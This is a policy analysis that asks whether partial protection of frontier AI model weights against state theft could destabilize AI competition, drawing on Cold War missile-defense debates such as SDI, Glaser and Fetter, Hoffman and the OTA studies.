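# Are imperfect defenses destabilizing? The missile defense argument applied to partial protection of frontier AI model weights

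## The question and the ideas it rests on

A missile defense system shoots down missiles before they reach their targets. During the Cold War, several American analysts came to think that a defense that let some warheads through could leave its owner worse off than no defense at all. The owner might take more risks, and its rival might become alarmed, build more missiles and, in a bad enough crisis, fire early. AI companies now face a similar defensive problem. They want to keep their most advanced models from being stolen, but their security is moderate and the most dangerous thieves work for large states. If the old argument applies here, moderate security could make the leading developer too sure of its lead and make its rivals believe they are already shut out.

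### Model weights and the theft of a copy

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights bit by bit over an enormous body of data, and afterward they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Producing the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) takes a vast amount of computing power, but copying them takes very little. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that a thief could zip and carry off a single copy. Anyone with that copy and enough suitable chips can run the model. The files are mostly in data centers, though according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, some are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

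A theft of model weights leaves the owner with the original but ends the owner's exclusive access. The usual measure of exclusivity is the lead, the time a rival would need to match the leading developer's present capability. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic, speaking in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, put the American lead over Chinese models at six to nine months. A theft of the newest weights would cut that to the time the thief needs to get them running, though the lead could grow again because the thief still needs chips and researchers to produce the next model. The risk of losing the lead this way is why the think tank IAPS worries most about models that companies use internally and have not yet released, which its *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* treats as the real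 frontier.

Distillation copies some of a model's ability without access to its weights. As Toner (2026) explained to a US Senate committee, a developer prompts one model to generate outputs and uses them as training data for another. Securing the weights does not prevent this, so a developer who is "shut out" of them could still gain some of the model's ability.

### Partial defenses, in numbers and in people

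A partial defense stops some attacks or attackers but not the most capable ones. In the missile debate it is commonly called a leaky shield, and the leak is measured by how many of the incoming warheads get through. Each one that does destroys its own target.

Whether a partial defense of model weights holds depends mostly on who is attacking. RAND's scale of security levels, drawn up by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, runs from SL1, which is enough against amateurs, to SL5, which would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* says that AI companies are far from SL5 but that the lower levels still matter. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage explains that the top level is so hard to reach because attackers have many possible ways in, they need to succeed only once, and states can spend enormous sums (the Stuxnet attack, which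 sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, reportedly cost around a billion dollars). He still thinks the weights are worth protecting.

The comparison with missiles is weaker here because a thief needs to succeed only once. Suppose a company's defenses defeat nine out of ten serious attempts, and a foreign service makes ten independent attempts. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, and one success yields the whole model. A missile shield with a 90 percent interception rate would save most of its owner's cities from ten warheads. A company may also never learn that its model has been copied, whereas a warhead hitting a city is obvious.

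### Deterrence, and what a shield does to it

Under nuclear deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because the other could still destroy it in retaliation. This threat works only if enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to hit back. Strategists call these weapons a second-strike force, and missile submarines at sea are the standard example. When both sides have such a force, neither can save its own population by attacking first. Cold War strategy centered on the odd claim that this mutual vulnerability helps keep the peace.

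The argument concerns two kinds of stability. Arms race stability means that neither side has a strong reason to build more because of what the other has built. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, thought nuclear deterrence favored this kind of stability because a state could offset its rival's spending on the ability to disarm it by spending much less on protecting its own retaliatory force. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation. A later Jervis essay, *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, explains how a crisis can go wrong even when both states prefer peace. If striking first brings a large advantage and war looks likely, a state may expect to be attacked if it doesn't strike. When it prepares for war, the other state sees the preparations and prepares too, and what the economist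 Thomas Schelling called the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" can lead to war. Jervis notes that the early theorists left out what each state expects continued peace to be worth, which matters because a state that expects to lose badly by waiting has less reason to wait.

Suppose the rival has 1,000 warheads and the owner adds a shield that can stop only 100 of them. If the rival fires everything, 900 arrive and the shield has made little difference. But if the owner strikes first and destroys 900 on the ground, the shield can stop the 100 that remain. (These numbers are invented, and no real shield has so clean a cutoff.) The shield is therefore most useful to its owner after a first strike, which is the scenario the rival fears most. Knowing this, the rival has a reason to build more warheads in quiet times and to launch sooner in a crisis. Charles Glaser, another political scientist,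 worked out this reasoning in detail for the Soviet-American case.

Deterrence reverses the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive." Under deterrence, Jervis wrote, "offensive weapons are those that provide defense," because a state that could protect its population would be free to attack or threaten to attack. The same interceptors could therefore be stabilizing or destabilizing, depending on what they protected. This is why some supporters of arms control opposed interceptors around cities but favored them around missile silos, where they would protect only the ability to retaliate.

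### Window bars and navies

The wider pattern is the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis contrasts it with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except criminals. Britain, by contrast, needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet strong enough to do that inevitably threatened any country with trade, colonies or a coast.

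The comparison between security around model weights and a missile shield gets stronger the more the model matters to the balance of power and the fewer other ways a rival has to catch up. There is good reason to doubt the comparison, since a guarded data center cannot invade anyone, and a rival who objects to the guards is objecting to the loss of a chance to steal. In that respect the security is more like bars on a house than like a navy. But Jervis distinguishes a passive kind of invulnerability, which lets a state stay relaxed and makes cooperation easier, from the kind that comes with superior power and gives the state a base from which to exploit others. If advanced AI brings its holder large military or economic advantages, the security protects a source of power over rivals, who had relied partly on the possibility of theft as insurance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of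 an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the view of some analysts that espionage could make any advantage from AI short-lived. A rival who held that view would worry less about being behind, but would find good security more threatening.

Misreading another state's intentions can do damage even when the material threat is small. At the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and Senator Tom Connally compared it to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. Jervis quotes the exchange as an example of a common failure of empathy, in which a government that knows it means no harm assumes that others know it too, and so takes any objection as proof of bad intentions. The other side makes the same mistake. The result is a political spiral, in which relations worsen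 because each side reads the other's protective measures as hostile. A government protecting model weights could easily make Connally's argument, though a state that objected might in fact intend to steal them.

None of this shows that states should leave themselves exposed. In the later essay, Jervis contrasts the spiral model with deterrence theory, which holds that wars start when states fail to make credible threats. He compares British conciliation of Germany in the 1930s with the crisis of 1914. Deterrence theory also holds that a threat is more credible when the state making it can protect its own people, which favors missile defense. For AI, the corresponding worry is that keeping security lax to reassure a rival would simply reward theft.

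### Two effects that can come apart

The case against partial defenses contains two claims, and it is a mistake to run them together.

The owner effect is the claim that a partial defense leads its owner to take more risk. This can happen because the owner overestimates how well the defense works. It can also happen when the owner judges the defense correctly, just as a climber with a rope will try harder routes than a climber without one. If the rope is as strong as the climber thinks, the climber is not making a mistake, although the total danger may not fall by much. Honest testing of the defense should reduce overconfidence, but it will not discourage an owner who already has the odds right and chooses to act more boldly because of the added safety.

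The rival effect is the claim that a partial defense alarms the rival into arming, racing or striking early. This can happen even when the owner is cautious, because the rival may see only the defense. Conversely, a reckless owner may not alarm a rival who knows how to get past the defense. For example, an AI developer could take risks because it believes it is ahead, unaware that a rival stole its weights months ago. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had already compromised it.

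Both effects depend on what decision makers believe. Jervis notes that they act on the vulnerability they feel, which can differ from their actual vulnerability. AI probably widens this gap. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count and that existing measures of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments can easily reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

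### An inference from two literatures

Nobody appears to have published the full argument as it applies to model weights. This report infers that application from research on missile defense and on the security of AI companies, so it is tentative.

Parts of this argument have already been made. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. If the loser can steal the winner's weights, the winner will not be the only one with AGI for long, so winning is worth less and losing does less harm. Better security raises the stakes and so gives both sides a reason to race harder. The post presents this as one plausible effect and does not claim that security does more harm than good. It does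 not discuss overconfidence or defenses that work only against weaker attackers.

*Peter Jordan's quick takes* comes closer to addressing partial protection. Jordan places the real world between no security and perfect security, and argues that each improvement in security makes racing more attractive because fewer actors can steal the weights. This seems right for the actors that an improvement shuts out, but it is less clear for a state that can still get in. The improvement hasn't changed that state's access, so the state has new reason to race only if it underestimates its own spies or expects the next improvement to lock them out.

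Other writers borrow from nuclear strategy for different purposes. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on what stabilized the Cold War rivalry to argue for making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that take lessons for AI from the nuclear field, but does not discuss missile defense as a precedent. One possible parallel in the review is the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal to put atomic energy under international control. According to one of the works Hatz covers, the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Hatz also lists the standard objections to the analogy, including that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies build it and that software is hard to monitor.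 Hatz answers that nuclear concepts can still help to state exactly where the two cases differ, and they should not be expected to do much more here.

Four questions bring out those differences, and they apply equally to a shield against missiles and to a lock on a data center.

- What gets through? For missiles this means how many warheads, and after whose first strike. For weights it means which attackers, and by which routes.
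- What does the owner believe gets through? Without an answer there is no telling overconfidence from deliberate risk-taking.
- What does the rival believe? The rival may be looking at the present defense or at the better one it expects in a few years.
- What can each of them do about it? A nuclear rival can add warheads. An AI rival can train its own models, distill the leader's, keep trying to steal, or turn to sabotage, which is the threat behind a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would deter bids for AI dominance by holding one another's AI infrastructure at risk. The owner, for its part, can slow down, offer reassurance or build a better lock.

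## The 1980s debate over a shield against Soviet missiles

In a televised speech on March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." The Defense Department created an organization for the research the following year, and the program became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. Its engineers hoped to attack Soviet missiles at every stage of flight, from just after launch to the last minute before impact. Reagan conceded in the same speech that defenses combined with offensive forces could look aggressive, and much of the debate that followed was about whether this concern was justified.

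The program aimed for less than the perfect protection that many people thought the speech had promised. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a study requested by two congressional committees, found that protecting the whole population against a determined Soviet effort was apparently not one of the program's goals. Officials described a plan in which researchers would first look for defenses that cost less than the missiles needed to get through them. A decision on development would come in the early or middle 1990s, and the two countries would then agree to add defenses and cut missiles together. Until that process was complete, the shield would let some missiles through, and preventing war would still depend on the threat of retaliation.

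Charles Glaser answered in two essays that make different assumptions about how well the technology would work. "Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad" (1984) supposes that both superpowers could have highly effective defenses and argues that they might still be no safer than under mutual vulnerability. One reason is that such a balance would be easy to upset. If both shields were perfect, a way to get ten warheads through would make an enormous difference, whereas ten more make none when each side can already land thousands. "Do We Want the Missile Defenses We Can Build?" (1985) considers the imperfect defenses that engineers might plausibly deliver and argues against them.

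Glaser (1990), in *Analyzing Strategic Nuclear Policy*, widened the comparison to include worlds of perfect defenses, American superiority and nuclear disarmament, and argued that the United States should give up trying to limit the damage from an all-out nuclear war. Glaser and Fetter (2001), in *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, later gave the most compact statement of the Cold War case against missile defense, dividing it into arguments about cost, striking first and political relations. They consider the cost argument the strongest. They also point out that the United States never preferred deterrence to defense, and that the dominant Cold War objection to a shield was that it would not work. The claim that a partly working shield could do harm, which this report applies to model weights, was secondary.

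### The price of getting one more warhead through

The cost argument compares what each side must pay to undo the other's latest purchase. Suppose, with invented prices, that a warhead costs $10 million and the interceptors needed to stop it cost $30 million. The defender spends $3 billion to stop 100 warheads. Its rival then spends $1 billion on 100 more, and as many get through as before. Both sides can repeat this for as long as they have money. According to Glaser and Fetter, the result would have been an arms race that left the United States just as vulnerable while making both nuclear forces much more expensive.

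Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, turned this reasoning into a test in February 1985. A new defense had to be "cost effective at the margin," meaning cheap enough to expand that the other side would have no reason to add missiles. If the prices in the example were reversed, the shield would pass, and a rational rival might give up the race. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that prices were already moving in the shield's favor, because computers, sensors and launches into orbit were getting cheaper while missiles were a mature technology with little left to gain. Soviet spokesmen disagreed and promised the United States more offensive weapons in reply. One Soviet source put the price of effective countermeasures at 1 to 2 percent of the shield's.

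The Office of Technology Assessment left the question open. It noted that two governments might calculate the ratio differently, and that while the answer stayed unclear, they could go through many expensive rounds of competition before either saw that it was futile. The Soviet Union had the production capacity for a few rounds. According to Defense Department figures in the study, it produced 100 intercontinental missiles and 200 submarine-launched ones in 1984, while the United States and most of its NATO allies produced no intercontinental missiles and 80 submarine-launched ones.

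The cost of overcoming a shield also depends on how the shield fails. Once a shield runs out of interceptors, each additional warhead the rival buys will land. If the shield instead stops a fixed share of incoming warheads, say 15 in every 16, the rival must buy sixteen to land one. A single cost ratio for "missile defense" hides this difference, which matters even more in a crisis.

The argument rests on two assumptions that Glaser and Fetter state, that the rival wants to restore its ability to retaliate and that it can afford to. Some experts doubted the first assumption. But if they were right and Moscow was willing to let its threat shrink, most of Americans' protection would come from cooperation and little from the shield.

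*Variable MADness* (strategicsimplicity, 2025), an essay on nuclear strategy, challenges the second assumption. It accepts that two capable superpowers could each preserve a retaliatory force cheaply, but argues that the Soviet Union was no longer capable enough to do so. The CIA estimated in the mid-1980s that the Soviet Union had been spending 16 to 18 percent of its national output on defense, probably at least double the American share, and a Russian historian has since put the figure at 25 percent. Soviet forces could not threaten American missile submarines, and Soviet submarines were vulnerable even near home. According to the essay, Soviet leaders seriously feared by the early 1980s that they would lose the ability to retaliate. A reader replied that keeping enough weapons to retaliate was much simpler than achieving the parity Moscow wanted, and that Soviet leaders instead feared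 Washington might think it could win a nuclear war.

Whoever is right about the Soviet economy, a rival that can restore its deterrent for a small sum has little cause for alarm, while one that cannot afford to do so has good cause for alarm but is in a poor position to race. Critics who claim that a shield is both easy to beat and frightening therefore need some further reason, such as uncertainty about what the shield will become or a scenario in which it performs far better than usual.

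### What a shield does to a first strike

The second Cold War argument provides that scenario. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads in silos (underground launch tubes), and a first strike with all of them leaves the victim 200 to fire back. These figures are invented too, and they assume for now that 200 survive however well the victim's own shield works. The table shows how many warheads land on a country that waits and on one that strikes first.

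| Shield on both sides | Land on the side that waits | Land on the side that strikes first | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 5 to 1 |
| Interceptors that stop 150 | 850 | 50 | 17 to 1 |
| Stops half of any attack | 500 | 100 | 5 to 1 |
| Stops 95 percent of any attack | 50 | 10 | 5 to 1 |

Without a shield, striking first is still ruinous, but waiting means absorbing an attack five times as large as the retaliation. The 150 interceptors stop three quarters of the retaliation, which raises the ratio to 17 to 1. A shield that stops half of any attack halves both numbers, so the ratio stays at 5 to 1.

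The difference in warheads between waiting and going first is another reasonable measure besides the ratio. It is 800 in both the first and second rows, so by this measure the interceptors change nothing, while the shield that stops half of any attack reduces the advantage of going first. But the interceptors do change whether a country could survive any of the outcomes. Suppose a leader thinks the country could survive 60 warheads but not 100. Without a shield, it could not survive any nuclear war. With 150 interceptors, it could survive one, but only by striking first. The leader on the other side can make the same calculation, and each knows that the other can.

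A shield that stops a fixed share of every attack can create the same danger, but only if it is extremely effective. In the last row, the danger arises if the most warheads a country could survive is between 10 and 50. For a moderately effective shield, the argument holds only if large attacks saturate it, using up its interceptors.

This condition is easy to meet, because every real shield has a limit. Hoffman (1983), in *Ballistic Missile Defenses and U.S. National Security*, the most important official study in favor of partial defenses, accepted that a large enough attack could overcome any of them. The danger depends on where the limit lies. In the example, a shield with 20 interceptors would barely affect either attack. One able to engage all 1,000 warheads would work equally well against the first strike and the retaliation. The dangerous capacity is in between, large enough to stop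 most of a weakened retaliation but much too small for a full attack.

The Defense Department estimated that part of the Soviet SS-18 missile force could destroy more than 80 percent of American silos, close to the table's 800 in 1,000. But the United States also had bombers and submarines. Robert Gates of the CIA told two Senate subcommittees in June 1985 that there was no realistic possibility of a Soviet system in the 1990s that could significantly threaten American missile submarines on patrol. American retaliation would therefore have been far larger than a modest Soviet shield could absorb. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that Soviet forces were also fairly survivable but had less redundancy, so the argument applied more strongly to Soviet worries about an American shield than to American worries about a Soviet one. The argument also requires both sides to have a reason to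 strike first, and Glaser and Fetter note that this reason is missing when one side has only a small arsenal.

### Silos and cities

The example has so far held the number of surviving warheads at 200, but interceptors that protect silos raise that number. In the original attack, 1,000 warheads destroyed 800, an average of 0.8 each. If interceptors stop 150 of the attacking warheads, the remaining 850 destroy only 680, which leaves 320 to fire back. All 320 arrive if the attacker has no shield over its cities. Using 150 interceptors to cover cities reduced the retaliation from 200 warheads to 50, whereas using 150 to cover silos raises it to 320 and makes a first strike less attractive than before.

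The effect is less clear when interceptors can either protect silos or stop retaliating warheads. The victim might use its 150 to save silos, and the attacker might use its own 150 against the 320 warheads fired back. Then 170 would land, slightly fewer than the 200 that would have landed if neither side had built defenses. The Office of Technology Assessment made the general point, without these numbers, that equal defenses on both sides reduce the retaliation if an attacker is willing and able to use more warheads against silos than the silos contain.

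A country that defends only its cities also puts itself at risk, because its missiles are still exposed. An opponent has a strong reason to strike them early, and the country has a reason to fire them before that happens. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the Soviet Union might end up in this position because its existing interceptors around Moscow could each defend only a fixed area, and a larger system of the same type would force it to choose between protecting cities and protecting silos.

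The obvious way to restore retaliation against a shielded opponent is to build more warheads, but these also strengthen a first strike. Suppose both sides have 150 interceptors over their cities, and one side, worried that only 50 of its warheads would get through in retaliation, adds 150 more warheads. Now 350 would survive a first strike and 200 would get through, as many as before the shields were built. But the same country could now strike first with 1,150 warheads, which at the same rate would destroy 920 of the opponent's 1,000. The remaining 80 are fewer than the 150 interceptors they would face, so the country would have something very close to a disarming first strike, and the opponent would presumably respond.

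Even a defense that protected only missile silos could look like the core of a much larger system. The Office of Technology Assessment advised that the United States would have to design such a defense so that its purpose was unmistakable, or the Soviet Union would respond to the larger system it expected. Because major weapons take years to develop and deploy, each side planned against the largest force the other might have by the time its own weapons were ready.

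### How each side reads the other's shield

The third argument concerns a political spiral. Glaser and Fetter write that each superpower could reasonably take the other's shield as a sign that it wanted a nuclear advantage to challenge the existing political order, and that the resulting fear would make war more likely.

Critics at the time argued that Moscow would see an American shield as an attempt to gain superiority and a first-strike capability, according to a summary of their case published by the Nautilus Institute (2012). The possible results they listed were a faster arms race, the probable end of arms control and even a preemptive Soviet attack. The summary adds that allied governments in Europe feared a protected United States would care less about their security.

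The Reagan administration's offer to share SDI technology with the world would have reassured Moscow if Moscow had believed it, but the United States had an obvious military reason not to carry it out. In June 1985, an interviewer suggested to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger that Moscow saw SDI as a bid for superiority. Weinberger replied that the offer proved otherwise, since nobody who wanted a war-winning capability would talk of sharing it. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that many people doubted the sharing would or should ever happen, partly because the more Soviet engineers knew about the system, the more easily they could defeat it.

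Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, was more direct. He said in 1985 that either side might gain a first-strike capability by having both offensive and defensive systems, and that Washington should therefore seek Soviet agreement first on the value of defenses and then on a stable way to introduce them. Critics saw much the same danger but drew a different conclusion.

This is the hardest of the three arguments to test. Some analysts held that the arms competition was purely a result of political hostility, not a cause of it, in which case a shield could hardly make relations worse. The prediction about arms control also looks poor in hindsight. In December 1987 the superpowers signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles, and *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense* (Holmes 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, credited pressure from SDI for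 Soviet agreement. But the United States never deployed the SDI shield, so the episode is better evidence about the effect of a research program than about the effect of a working defense.

### Denying the attacker confidence

A panel of outside experts led by Fred Hoffman made a serious case for partial defenses. The Defense Department had asked the panel to think about strategy after Reagan's speech. In its October 1983 report, the panel argued that opponents had wrongly judged defenses by how many people they would save from an attack on cities. Soviet planners, it said, cared more about being confident that they could destroy particular military targets, so a shield that made success doubtful could deter them even if it let many missiles through.

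Hoffman gives an example with four layers, each of which destroys half of the warheads that reach it, so one in sixteen (0.5⁴) gets through all four. If the Soviet Union fired 5,000 warheads at American cities, around 300 would arrive, which Hoffman calls catastrophic. But Hoffman estimates that an attacker who wanted to destroy one specific command post would need to fire at least 30 warheads at it, and double or triple that number for high confidence. The arithmetic supports this estimate, since thirty warheads give about an 86 percent chance that at least one arrives, and sixty give about 98 percent. At sixty per target, 5,000 warheads would cover 83 targets, but a serious attack would have to destroy hundreds.

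A partial shield has an even larger effect on small attacks. Hoffman worried about a limited strike on the ports and airfields through which American reinforcements would reach Europe. Without defenses, a handful of missiles could be enough, and a Soviet leader might gamble that so small an attack would not provoke full-scale retaliation. With a partial shield in place, that leader would have to fire many more missiles, which defeats the purpose of a limited attack, or give up the plan.

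Holmes applied the same reasoning to crises. He blamed instability on the absence of defenses, because unprotected land-based missiles invite attack. Against a shield, he argued, a carefully coordinated strike might destroy the silos but miss the command centers, or hit both and miss the bombers. Holmes also cited calculations by the George C. Marshall Institute, a Washington research organization, that destroying 1,000 top-priority installations behind a 90 percent effective shield would take 38,000 warheads, more than four times as many as the Soviet Union had. That is 38 warheads per target, which gives roughly a 98 percent chance that at least one gets through.

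These calculations all assume that the shield stops the same fraction of warheads however many arrive. Hoffman acknowledges this for the four-layer example, where the 6 percent figure applies only up to the shield's total capacity to intercept. The two sides were largely describing different shields, since Glaser's first-strike argument works for a shield that runs out and Hoffman's works for one that doesn't.

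Hoffman came close to acknowledging this near the end of the report, conceding that a defense that was highly effective up to some threshold, but failed very rapidly against larger attacks, might reduce stability if its owner's offensive forces were vulnerable. Hoffman thought the layers meant to hit missiles early in flight could have this weakness, and hoped other layers would compensate. The report also requires that defenses be hard to attack, robust against countermeasures and cheaper to expand than the Soviet missile force. These are essentially Nitze's conditions, and they cover most of the critics' fears. The panel could not say whether any real system would meet them, because nobody had yet specified a design.

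The argument from uncertainty has a further limit. Doubt deters a planner when the whole attack has to work at once and failure means retaliation, but a thief who can keep trying is not in that position.

Doubt also affects the two sides differently in peacetime than in a crisis. Holmes expected cautious Soviet planners to assume that American defenses were better than they were, and Hoffman thought that the Soviets rated defenses more highly than Americans did. The Heritage Foundation's *While Opposing Reagan's SDI, Moscow Pushes Its Own Star Wars* adds that Soviet planners saw value in imperfect defenses of their own. Supporters welcomed this, since a rival who overrates a shield will be slower to attack it, but the same rival will also order more missiles than it needs. The Office of Technology Assessment called it a paradox that uncertainty about an attack makes an aggressor less willing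 to risk one in a crisis, but also gives both sides an incentive to remove the uncertainty by building more weapons, defenses and countermeasures.

### The dangerous middle

To compare the two cases, the Office of Technology Assessment assumed that both superpowers had defenses of roughly equal quality and sorted those defenses into four levels.

- At level 1, each side can protect some of its missile silos. This should make a crisis a little safer, though analysts disagreed about how much silos mattered when submarines could retaliate anyway.
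- At level 2, each can save most of its silos or a large part of its cities, but not both.
- At level 3, each can reliably save most silos and some cities. A first strike gains little, and retaliation would still be terrible.
- At level 4, few or no warheads reach anything. Neither side has much reason to strike first, although someone could still smuggle a bomb into a city.

Level 2 was the one that alarmed the study's analysts. As supporters argued, a Soviet planner would be less confident of destroying American silos. But either side might also be able to strike first, use its shield against the weakened retaliation, and suffer relatively little damage. In the worst case, each side could ensure its own survival only by striking first, and this could happen even if the two shields were equally good. So the danger in a crisis would not rise or fall steadily as defenses grew. Two countries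 that started with no defenses and hoped to reach level 3 or 4 might have to spend years at level 2 first.

If the United States reached level 3 while Soviet defenses lagged well behind, it could in theory win a nuclear war with tolerable losses, but only by striking first. Soviet leaders would have to consider that possibility whatever the United States said about its intentions. Vulnerable shields could be even more dangerous than unequal ones. If each side's orbiting weapons were vulnerable only to the other's, the side that fired first might leave its opponent defenseless.

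The Office of Technology Assessment declined to say whether missile defense would, on balance, make crises more or less stable. The answer depended on what each shield covered, how well the missiles behind it would survive, and what leaders on each side believed about the other. The office thought a proper assessment would take many hundreds of computer simulations and still not prove the net effect good or bad. It concluded more firmly that serious instability could follow if either side deployed defenses without an arms control agreement covering both offense and defense.

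Nearly everyone in this debate wrote about how the Soviet Union would respond. The conduct of the shield's owner, the United States, got less attention, and mostly from people who wanted it to change. Holmes thought it hard to believe that a president would use nuclear weapons to defend Europe when a major exchange could kill 140 million Americans, and Hoffman expected partial defenses to make American guarantees to allies more credible. The strategist Colin Gray went further, calling for forces that would let the United States begin a nuclear exchange expecting to gain from it. Each of these is an example of the owner effect, and none requires the owner to be overconfident. The Office of Technology Assessment raised the matter only in a footnote suggesting that leaders' beliefs about how stable a crisis would be could affect their willingness to take actions that might start one.

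## The 2001 case against limited national missile defense

By 2001 the United States was planning a much smaller defense against different enemies. A commission led by Donald Rumsfeld had warned in 1998 that North Korea or Iran could build a missile able to reach the United States about five years after deciding to do so, and a few weeks later North Korea launched a three-stage rocket. The Clinton administration planned to start with 100 interceptors in Alaska and work up to 250 at two sites. Each would carry a device that steered itself into an incoming warhead in space. The planners expected to face only a handful of missiles, but the United States could fire the same interceptors at Russian or Chinese warheads. China had only about 20 single-warhead missiles that could reach the United States.

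Glaser and Fetter doubted that this system would work. Interceptors of this general kind had hit their targets in only five of 21 tests. An attacker could also hide the warhead in one of a cloud of balloons. Light and heavy objects follow the same path in space, so the defender would struggle to tell which balloon held the warhead. Any country able to build the missile and a nuclear warhead could probably manage the balloons too. But Washington seemed likely to deploy the system anyway, so their 2001 article considers the consequences both if it works and if it fails.

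### Small attackers and major powers

The Cold War objections to missile defense mostly disappear when the attacker is small. The United States can outspend a country like North Korea by ten to one or more, so it hardly matters if a missile costs less than the interceptors needed to stop it. North Korea could not destroy American nuclear forces by striking first, so a crisis would not give both sides the same reason to strike early. An imperfect defense also does more good against a small attack, because stopping two warheads out of three might save two cities, while stopping two out of several thousand would make almost no difference.

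China's intercontinental force was so small that even a limited defense might have been able to engage all of it. Glaser and Fetter returned to the subject in *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), which notes that analysts often assume four or five interceptors for each incoming warhead. At that rate, 100 interceptors could engage 20 to 25 warheads, which was China's entire intercontinental force in 2001, even if the United States had not attacked any of it first. Dean Wilkening, a Stanford analyst who favored a limited shield, proposed stopping at about 20 interceptors in *Keeping National Missile Defense in Perspective* (2002). These could engage four or five warheads, enough to defend against a new missile state but not against China.

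Russia had more than 6,000 deployed warheads, but Glaser and Fetter report that it might have only about 150 left if an American attack caught its forces at normal readiness. A defense of 100 to 250 interceptors could then weaken Russia's retaliation. Glaser and Fetter consider such an attack extremely unlikely, but they note that the United States judged its own forces by how they would fare in the same situation.

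### What a rival infers from a shield

If a shield worked, Russia and China would have to fear coercion. For example, the United States could intervene in a war over Taiwan with less reason to worry about Chinese retaliation.

Glaser and Fetter also make the less obvious claim that a missile defense can raise suspicion about US motives even if it does not work. They first apply this to a large system aimed openly at Russia and China. Leaders in Moscow and Beijing, they argue, believe that the threat of retaliation already keeps the United States safe. If Washington still makes a determined effort to neutralize their missiles, those leaders will conclude that it wants more than safety, even if the effort fails.

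A limited shield sends a weaker signal because there is an innocent explanation for it. Still, an America that wanted to challenge China would be more likely to build one than an America that did not, so Beijing should raise its estimate of American hostility at least a little. How much depends on the shield's size. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Beijing initially sees a 20 percent chance that Washington is hostile. It thinks a hostile Washington would build a small shield with 90 percent probability, and a benign one, worried about North Korea, with 60 percent. If Washington builds the shield, Beijing's estimate should rise from 20 to 27 percent. If the shield is far bigger than the North Korean threat could justify, a benign Washington might have only a 10 percent chance of building it. With the other numbers unchanged, Beijing's estimate should then rise to 69 percent. The interceptors'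 success rate matters here only to the extent that the builder's expectations about it affected the decision to build.

Governments also build weapons for domestic reasons, which weakens the inference. Sankaran and Fetter (2022), in *Defending the United States*, blame the system's rushed deployment on fear of North Korea, party politics and faith in American technology. Republicans had promised a national missile defense in their 1994 election manifesto and then used the issue against President Clinton. A rival who understood these motives would infer less about American aims. Glaser and Fetter doubted that China's leaders would interpret the system so charitably, since many of them, especially in the military, already thought American policy was designed to keep China down.

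A rival might also react to a shield it knows how to beat because it fears the owner's confidence in the shield. Deploying the system would suggest that the United States believed it worked. Chinese leaders could be confident of getting through and still worry that Americans thought otherwise and would take risks accordingly. Glaser and Fetter expected China to respond by deploying more warheads than the shield could possibly handle, so that Washington could not doubt China's ability to get through. In this case the rival effect results from the owner effect, or at least from the rival's fear of it. A state that had secretly broken into an AI company could not correct the company's overconfidence so easily, because revealing the break-in would probably end its access.

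Russia had less money to spend, but it could respond in a cheaper and more dangerous way by keeping more missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack. Its warning network was decaying, and in 1995 the launch of a Norwegian research rocket had set off an alarm serious enough to activate President Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase." Russia's reaction to a limited shield could therefore make an accidental launch more likely, even though some Americans wanted the shield as protection against one. Many such accidents would also overwhelm the shield, because a single Russian submarine carried 48 to 200 warheads.

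### Growth from a small base

The slow part of building a national shield is the network of radars, satellites and command systems. Once this works, adding interceptors is comparatively quick, so even a small shield gives its owner what Glaser and Fetter call a "running start" on a larger one. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which tightly limited American and Soviet defenses, restricted radars for this reason. The US Navy was also developing interceptors against shorter-range missiles, and Russia could reasonably fear that the United States would connect these to the same sensors. The United States could probably build interceptors much faster than Russia could build intercontinental missiles. The Russians and Chinese experts both worried that the United States could expand a shield significantly within a short time. According to Sankaran and Fetter, Clinton's chief negotiator,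 Strobe Talbott, recalled Russian worst-case calculations in which American precision weapons disabled 90 percent of Russia's deterrent and a shield stopped the rest. The Chinese experts also argued that American promises of restraint offered little assurance, and cited the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, which President George W. Bush announced in December 2001.

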